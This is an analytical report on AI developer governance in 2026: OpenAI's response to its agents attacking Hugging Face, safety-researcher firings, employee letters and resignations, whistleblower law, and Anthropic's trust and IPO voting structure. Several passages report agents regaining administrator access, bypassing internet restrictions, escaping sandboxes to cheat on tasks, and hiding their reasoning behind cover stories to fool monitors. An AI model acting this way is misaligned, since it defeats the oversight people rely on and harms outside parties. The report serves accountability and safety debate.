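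OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and monitors much more of what they do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's figure that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running of models) being monitored. If OpenAI uses 100 units of computing power, 30 of them for inference that it monitors, the monitoring takes about 6 more units. That matters for a company short of chips, but it is much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power.

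Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The old framework focused on the risks of releasing a finished model. The July attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, which shows that a developer can do serious damage while fully following a release policy.

### More disclosure, and more caution

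OpenAI disclosed a great deal about the attack. Its technical report includes the embarrassing advice of 27 June, which outsiders would not otherwise have known about. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine internal records and publish their own findings. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had mentioned only Hugging Face and four unnamed services. The larger number comes from a broader review of OpenAI's agents, so it isn't a count of the July attack's victims.

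The outside investigation was still small. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026). They reported that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But because they focused on that week, the account of the earlier warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself, and those warnings are the best evidence about how the company was run.

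One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, and thought legislators might have to require it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR made a similar but less formal proposal, asking companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

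OpenAI's statements could also be accurate but not very informative. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a model related to Astra had regained administrator access to the company's own systems on 19 July, using material that other agents had left behind. This model wasn't meant for release and hadn't attacked Hugging Face, so the July statement was true, but it would have led readers to underestimate the connection between OpenAI's next product and the incidents.

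Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what agents think.

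OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. When the researchers published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, the company replied that it agreed with their recommendations and would do so.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more of the same information. But employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the careful ones will talk to METR less. That would weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings.

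Official scrutiny gives companies another reason for caution. A frank internal memo about a near miss helps engineers, but investigators and people suing the company may also want to read it. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission was looking into several AI companies. OpenAI's lawyers had been central to its response since July, when the company hired CrowdStrike and other experts to assist outside counsel. Companies often hire experts this way after a breach, partly because it can help keep the findings confidential.

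On the whole, scrutiny seems to have made OpenAI disclose more as a company but made it riskier for individual employees to talk. The formal disclosures are useful, but employees will probably be the first to notice another incident like the message board.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other developers had trouble with their agents too. According to METR, as cited by The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports can't establish which company is the most careful, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't.

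Moving tests to an outside company doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. On 29 July Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported to OpenAI that it had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, and OpenAI's model attacked the real site, which it could reach without escaping the test environment.

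In mid-August, Anthropic saw no need for a pause, according to Constantin. But at the end of the month, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had apparently stopped these activities without pausing development as a whole. In November it delayed by six weeks the pretraining of new frontier models, the stage in which they learn from huge amounts of data. InfoCom reports that Anthropic described this decision as independent of any security incident. If so, Anthropic slowed down without an accident to prompt it, unlike OpenAI in its first pause.

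### Whether the brakes worked

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had been very expensive and had delayed its research, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI later said pausing had hurt it competitively. The August and September pauses add up to 25 days, about half the time that a model typically stays on top of Epoch's index, so a developer that paused for that long could lose the top spot. OpenAI also didn't know whether its rivals were being equally careful, and Anthropic had said it couldn't promise to stop in that situation.

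The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either pause. OpenAI had planned the release, its rivals were launching new models, and investors were deciding whether to give it more money. OpenAI held the model back because it found a problem in its own tests, though as far as anyone has reported, the model hadn't harmed anybody outside the company.

OpenAI has been able to bear the cost of the pauses so far. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and it says its revenue kept growing fast that quarter. Nobody knows how much faster the company would have grown without the pauses, and OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifice look large. The pauses were still a sacrifice, but they don't show what OpenAI would do if caution threatened its survival.

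The case against OpenAI rests mainly on the order of events. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May, found the message board again in June and discovered a takeover in early July. None of these discoveries led to more than a short interruption. OpenAI began its long pause only after another company had suffered a break-in and gone to the police. The failure is worse because the hacking tests were themselves a safety measure, and the people running them were supposed to be looking for danger.

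Both readings are right about different months. OpenAI's safeguards failed in June and July but worked much better in September. OpenAI learned of the 20 September incident without needing an outside victim to report it, and apparently began its 11-day pause the same day. The improvement could be temporary. NASA also became more careful after Challenger, but lost Columbia 17 years later in much the same way.

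The repairs are also hard for outsiders to check. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. If OpenAI stopped a run over a warning like the one on 27 June, without regulators, reporters or its own staff already watching, that would be stronger evidence of change.

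## Employees as a source of pressure and of restraint

Employees usually learn that a new model is dangerous before outsiders do, and no frontier developer can build the next model without them. This dependence gives them power, which OpenAI's staff used in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman as CEO. Since then, employees at several companies have tried to use it to make their employers more careful.

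### Why the same power works in both directions

The few people who can train a frontier model learned much of what they know by working on earlier ones. A company that loses one of them can't quickly teach a replacement, and a rival that hires them gains their knowledge at once. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief accused him of exaggerating.

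This demand makes it safer for researchers to criticize their employer, because they could quickly find work at a rival. But it also makes caution riskier for companies. If one pauses, researchers who want to work on the best models may leave for a competitor that hasn't, and take what they know with them.

Owning shares also gives employees reasons both to hurry and to be careful. Suppose an employee owns $1.5 million of stock, and a two-month delay would lower the share price by 5 percent, costing the employee $75,000. A disaster that ruined the company would cost the whole $1.5 million, so the employee gains on average if the delay lowers the chance of ruin by more than 5 percentage points. An employee who plans to sell soon has less reason to favor the delay, because the disaster may come after the sale.

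The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain. Those who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping critics inside and arguing.

### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an exit agreement in which they promised never to disparage the company or reveal the promise. If they refused to sign, they could lose even their vested shares, which they had already earned by staying long enough. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its occasional share sales, the main way to turn shares in a private company into cash.

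Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the terms, although his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to vested shares, and had never carried it out. Vox then found the terms in company documents bearing his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

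OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat to take them could still work, since the company has no reason to carry it out against an employee who signs and keeps quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people kept quiet for this reason.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. An engineer who thought a company was testing a dangerous model too hastily might have no crime to report. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

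- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- Staff should be able to criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

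The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed, and the documents the employee releases might also help a competitor. Without it, a company could follow the other three principles and still ignore every warning. Engadget reported that OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its existing board-led safety committee. The reply did not commit the company to the principles.

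### The safety teams that OpenAI closed

Some employees can restrain a company as part of their jobs if it gives them the means. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

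That was less than it sounded, because the amount was fixed. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would have shrunk from a fifth of the total to a fiftieth. Even so, people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, shortly after Sutskever, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team, which the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* described as one of the company's most high-profile safety groups.

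OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. This can be sensible because it lets safety researchers work alongside the people who build the models. But they may also report to managers with release dates to meet, which is what the Columbia investigators wanted to prevent at NASA. Once a team is disbanded, nobody can compare its budget with what the company promised.

OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people whose job was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Mission Alignment hadn't done the technical work that Superalignment did, so its closure is weaker evidence that OpenAI was neglecting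 safety.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of rival developers published a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

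A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen* (2026) later put the total at 1,386. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

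He also reproduced an estimate that 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed on the first day. These figures are rough, because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Mowshowitz thought a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours, Anthropic outright and OpenAI more cautiously. OpenAI wrote that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The endorsements required little of the companies, since the signatories had asked the government, rather than their employers, to act.

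*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies. At Anthropic, at least, where the chief executive also signed the letter, it looks more like staff and management lobbying the government together. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because they feared trouble at work or disliked publicity.

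Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger by writing that society "may need" to buy time, when many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about how bad the risk was, or whether to slow down now, could still sign. He was probably right that a blunter letter would have got fewer signatures, but the vague wording also meant that no company could fail to do what the letter asked.

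### Resignations in 2026

Employees who resign can speak more freely than those who sign a letter while still employed, but their reasons for leaving are often unclear. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), an Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours of each other. CNN (2026) couldn't establish why, and Elon Musk said he had reorganised the company to speed up growth.

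Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that had more than 115 million views by 9 September. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

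Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains, but he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected racing companies to cut corners eventually. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what a well-informed insider feared, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

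Critics say such warnings are hype meant to raise the companies' valuations and attract favourable regulation (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). That explains Coxon's behaviour poorly, because he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, and said he was leaving the industry. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

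Two of his colleagues backed parts of his account while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his explanation that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

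It speaks well of Anthropic that its employees could post this while the company was preparing to list its shares. But their posts also show that even extreme worry among employees may do little to restrain a company. Employees can think their work might end in catastrophe and still consider it their duty to continue if they believe that a worse developer would take over.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned around the beginning of October with a more ordinary complaint. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction. Robinson blamed a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve each problem as it comes up. He cited the September incident in which a model got around its internet restrictions. A monitor should have shut the model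 down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). OpenAI responded that it pauses training and holds back releases when it needs to slow down.

### Doubts about the newest models

In November 2026 the doubts spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted to stop training new models or keep them for internal use.

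The sources said that more capable models are better at the cheating that reinforcement learning can teach, including getting around safeguards. They also said that models have become harder to monitor, because the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people checking it.

Some sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited its delay in pretraining a recent model. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

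Anthropic was right on that point, as the attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased prototype had shown. A developer that kept its best models to itself would also have an advantage that outsiders could not share or easily examine.

The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but it can't show how common they are. Its two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but some worked elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly 16,000 employees by the LinkedIn count. Readers also can't check whether anonymous sources have a grudge or a stake in a rival.

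The article drew a response from Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares also fell below their listing price for the first time that morning. The article may not have caused the fall, but employees who own shares will have noticed that warnings can coincide with a drop in the share price.

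### Where an employee can take a warning

An employee who doesn't want to quit or call a reporter has a few other options.

| Channel | What it covers | What it leaves out | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotlines and reporting policies | Concerns about safety or misconduct, some of them anonymous | The company investigates itself | Outsiders can rarely see any |
| Going to the directors | Anything the directors will listen to | Staff without contacts on the board may struggle to reach them | OpenAI executives' complaints helped bring about Altman's dismissal in 2023 |
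| California's SB 53 | Reports by safety staff to officials or superiors about catastrophic danger or breaches of the law | Most other staff, lesser dangers and the press | The state's first yearly summary is due in 2027 |
| EU whistleblower law | Reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, and in some cases going public | Dangers that break no EU rule | Protection for these reports began only in August 2026 |

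Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report anonymously that the company was breaking its own rules, and let them go to the board if their complaint was about the official in charge of those rules. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who convinced the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have a powerful ally. But employees who see only the redacted Risk Reports may not know there is a problem to raise.

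SB 53 enacts part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Developers may not punish safety staff for protected reports or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

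However, the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which probably wouldn't include a researcher like Coxon who trained models. Unless the developer has broken SB 53, the employee also needs reasonable grounds to see a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone at OpenAI who saw agents using a message board in June 2026 would have struggled to show that. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people employees may safely inform, so it may not help in a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's firing.

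Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would fill some of these gaps by covering contractors and reports of security failures. It would not protect people who go straight to the press, as most of the best-known critics have done.

### Whether staff slow their companies down

Google's staff have restrained the company at least once. In 2018 around 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The demand was hard to evade because it concerned a single contract that Google could end. But Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had a new agreement with the Pentagon.

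The evidence from 2026 is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in the weeks after Pacing the Frontier, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw these as a direct result of the letter. But both companies had just discovered that their agents had attacked outsiders, which was reason enough to pause. The letter may have made a pause easier to defend to colleagues and investors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

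Employees have been much more united when their jobs and shares were at risk. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter for Altman, compared with about 3 percent who signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 2023 letter concerned an emergency that affected everyone at the company, while Pacing the Frontier concerned a policy that many employees may never have studied. Still, only the 2023 signers threatened to leave.

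Employees who wanted more caution would also find it harder to make such a threat. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could have followed Altman to Microsoft and kept building AI there. Researchers who left a company because it was going too fast would get plenty of offers from its rivals, but accepting them would help those rivals go faster.

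## Who can overrule management: Anthropic's trust at its stock market listing, and Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Employees can rarely stop a model on their own, so restraint usually depends on somebody with formal power over the chief executive. In most listed companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive and shareholders can replace the directors. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect most of its directors, and kept this arrangement when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

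### How the trust works

The trust dates from 2023 and has seats for five trustees. Anthropic wrote that it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors therefore have no vote on who becomes a trustee.

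In October 2026 one seat on Anthropic's trust was empty. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) named the four trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, had joined that month.

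Only Shah remained of the five trustees from 2023. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, had left, and none of the four then serving had a similar background. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His criticism is fair, although the trustees don't evaluate models themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, so they mainly need to recognise a director who would listen to a technical warning and act on it.

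The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The Information reported that the trust once controlled only one of five seats. By October 2026 it controlled four of seven and had filled three of those four with Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

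The trust's fourth seat was vacant. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors held the three seats the trust did not fill, so the board could split three to three. Under the rules at the time, loops notes, the chief executive broke ties. The trust had the right to a majority, but until it filled its fourth seat, Amodei could win any evenly split vote.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. This is slower than the process at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors could simply vote. The delay could give the trustees time to explain themselves, but it would also give a chief executive time to organise resistance.

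According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither has built AI systems, but Narasimhan runs a company that must convince a regulator a new drug is safe before selling it. AI developers would benefit from directors who are used to that kind of requirement.

### What the founders hold

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. It describes five classes of shares, some of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

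| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
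| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide almost any general shareholder vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had modelled the arrangement on the one that gives Palantir's founders control of the data analysis company.

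The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and just over half of the votes.

Anthropic said in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their control protects a costly safety decision from impatient investors. It also protects the founders from investors who want more caution, such as a pension fund that owns shares in every industry a catastrophe could damage. Some safety advocates thought the company was gathering too much power. In the week of the listing, an open letter denounced its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

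### Who could change the trust's terms

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, because such a body was untested and the trustees might be wrong or unreasonable. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, under which the Class T share can't become ordinary stock unless the trust agrees. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

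In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, about companies that give someone the job of guarding their mission. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, though he doesn't think Anthropic has solved the conflict between mission and profit. One difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. This can be an advantage, because if nobody can legally remove a guardian, people who disagree with it will look for other ways to do so, as OpenAI's staff and investors did in 2023.

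The paper came out before the prospectus, in which the founders gained their 50.1 percent. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also says an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore be the ones who have given up the most money, which should make them less likely to vote to raise the share price. They may still be loyal to the founders they work for.

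If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a legal vote to the same alliance of managers and staff that defeated OpenAI's board. A vote is less likely to wreck the company than a mass resignation. But the trust would then be able to restrain the founders only while enough employees agreed with it or stayed out of the dispute, so trustees who planned to act against Amodei would have to convince the staff.

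### What Anthropic sold, and what it told the buyers

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. About 956 million were new shares, and the founders sold more than 23 million of their own. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

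In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. If they did, demand from other investors more than offset it. The founders' control didn't deter buyers either, which is less surprising because 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

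Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. It also said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies and warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. On safety, it warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term.

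The warning is useful because investors who have read it can hardly claim later that a delay surprised them. But Anthropic says only that it might put safety first. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan, and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. As he reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but thinks the whole industry should take other steps to slow down.

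On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, saying Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Unlike the company's current safety policy, his statement makes no exception for when rivals are careless. But it also provides no way to tell when Anthropic has broken it, so the policy remains the better guide to what the company has promised.

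Investors' votes are only one source of commercial pressure. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, and it can't cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. If it lost customers because of a long delay, it would still have to pay for the computers, even if they brought in too little revenue, whoever controlled the board.

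Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the two share sales added about $105 billion. Together, these would cover the cloud payments for roughly four or five years if nothing else changed. Amodei's claim that the money makes it easier "to do the right thing" is therefore plausible for a delay of a few months, which the company can now easily afford. It is less convincing for a delay of several years, because Anthropic is raising the money to buy more computing power, and its commitments for computing and data centres already total about $900 billion.

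### What a public benefit corporation's directors may do

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

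Legal form makes little difference to ordinary delays, such as holding a model back for two months of testing. Directors of any Delaware company could justify such a delay by explaining that a disaster would hurt shareholders too. Judges rarely second-guess these decisions if the directors informed themselves and had no personal conflict of interest.

The form matters more when directors admit that shareholders will lose money and get nothing in return. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising website, who had tried to protect its role as a community service from a minority shareholder, eBay. He held that directors of a for-profit corporation can't openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. Anthropic's directors could adopt such a policy, within reason, and could turn down the highest bid for the company if they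 thought the bidder would be reckless.

Shareholders can sue directors over how they strike the balance, but only if they own enough stock. Members of the public can't, even if the company has harmed them, though they could still sue over the harm itself. In an unlisted company, the shareholders suing need 2 percent between them, which at Anthropic's valuation in May would have been worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Since the listing, thousands of investors may therefore be able to sue, where hardly anybody could before.

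Such a shareholder could complain that the directors had neglected profits or humanity, but either complaint would probably fail. The law protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it, so in practice it allows directors to be careful but hardly requires it. Delaware introduced this corporate form in 2013, and no court there is known to have held directors liable for balancing the two interests badly, so nobody can be sure where the limits are.

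The law also doesn't do much to stop a company from giving up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only a simple majority of shareholders' votes to do so, unless its charter requires more. But the directors have to propose the change first, and at Anthropic the trust elects most of them. The trust therefore helps preserve the legal status that protects the directors it elects when they put safety before profit.

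### What a listing changes

Listed companies have to publish their results every quarter, and analysts compare the figures with their forecasts. Even before Anthropic's shares began trading, Mowshowitz described its 45 percent revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 as "not good growth", because the company had previously grown faster and rivals did better. A company that releases a model in October instead of September may report a disappointing quarter even if the delay does no harm to its business.

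In a survey published in 2005 by the economists Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, around 80 percent of about 400 financial executives, mostly at listed companies, said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Cutting safety testing, like cutting maintenance, saves money immediately, while the damage may take longer to appear. But most of these executives worked for companies whose shareholders could replace the board. Anthropic's shareholders can't, so its managers have more freedom to ignore a bad quarter.

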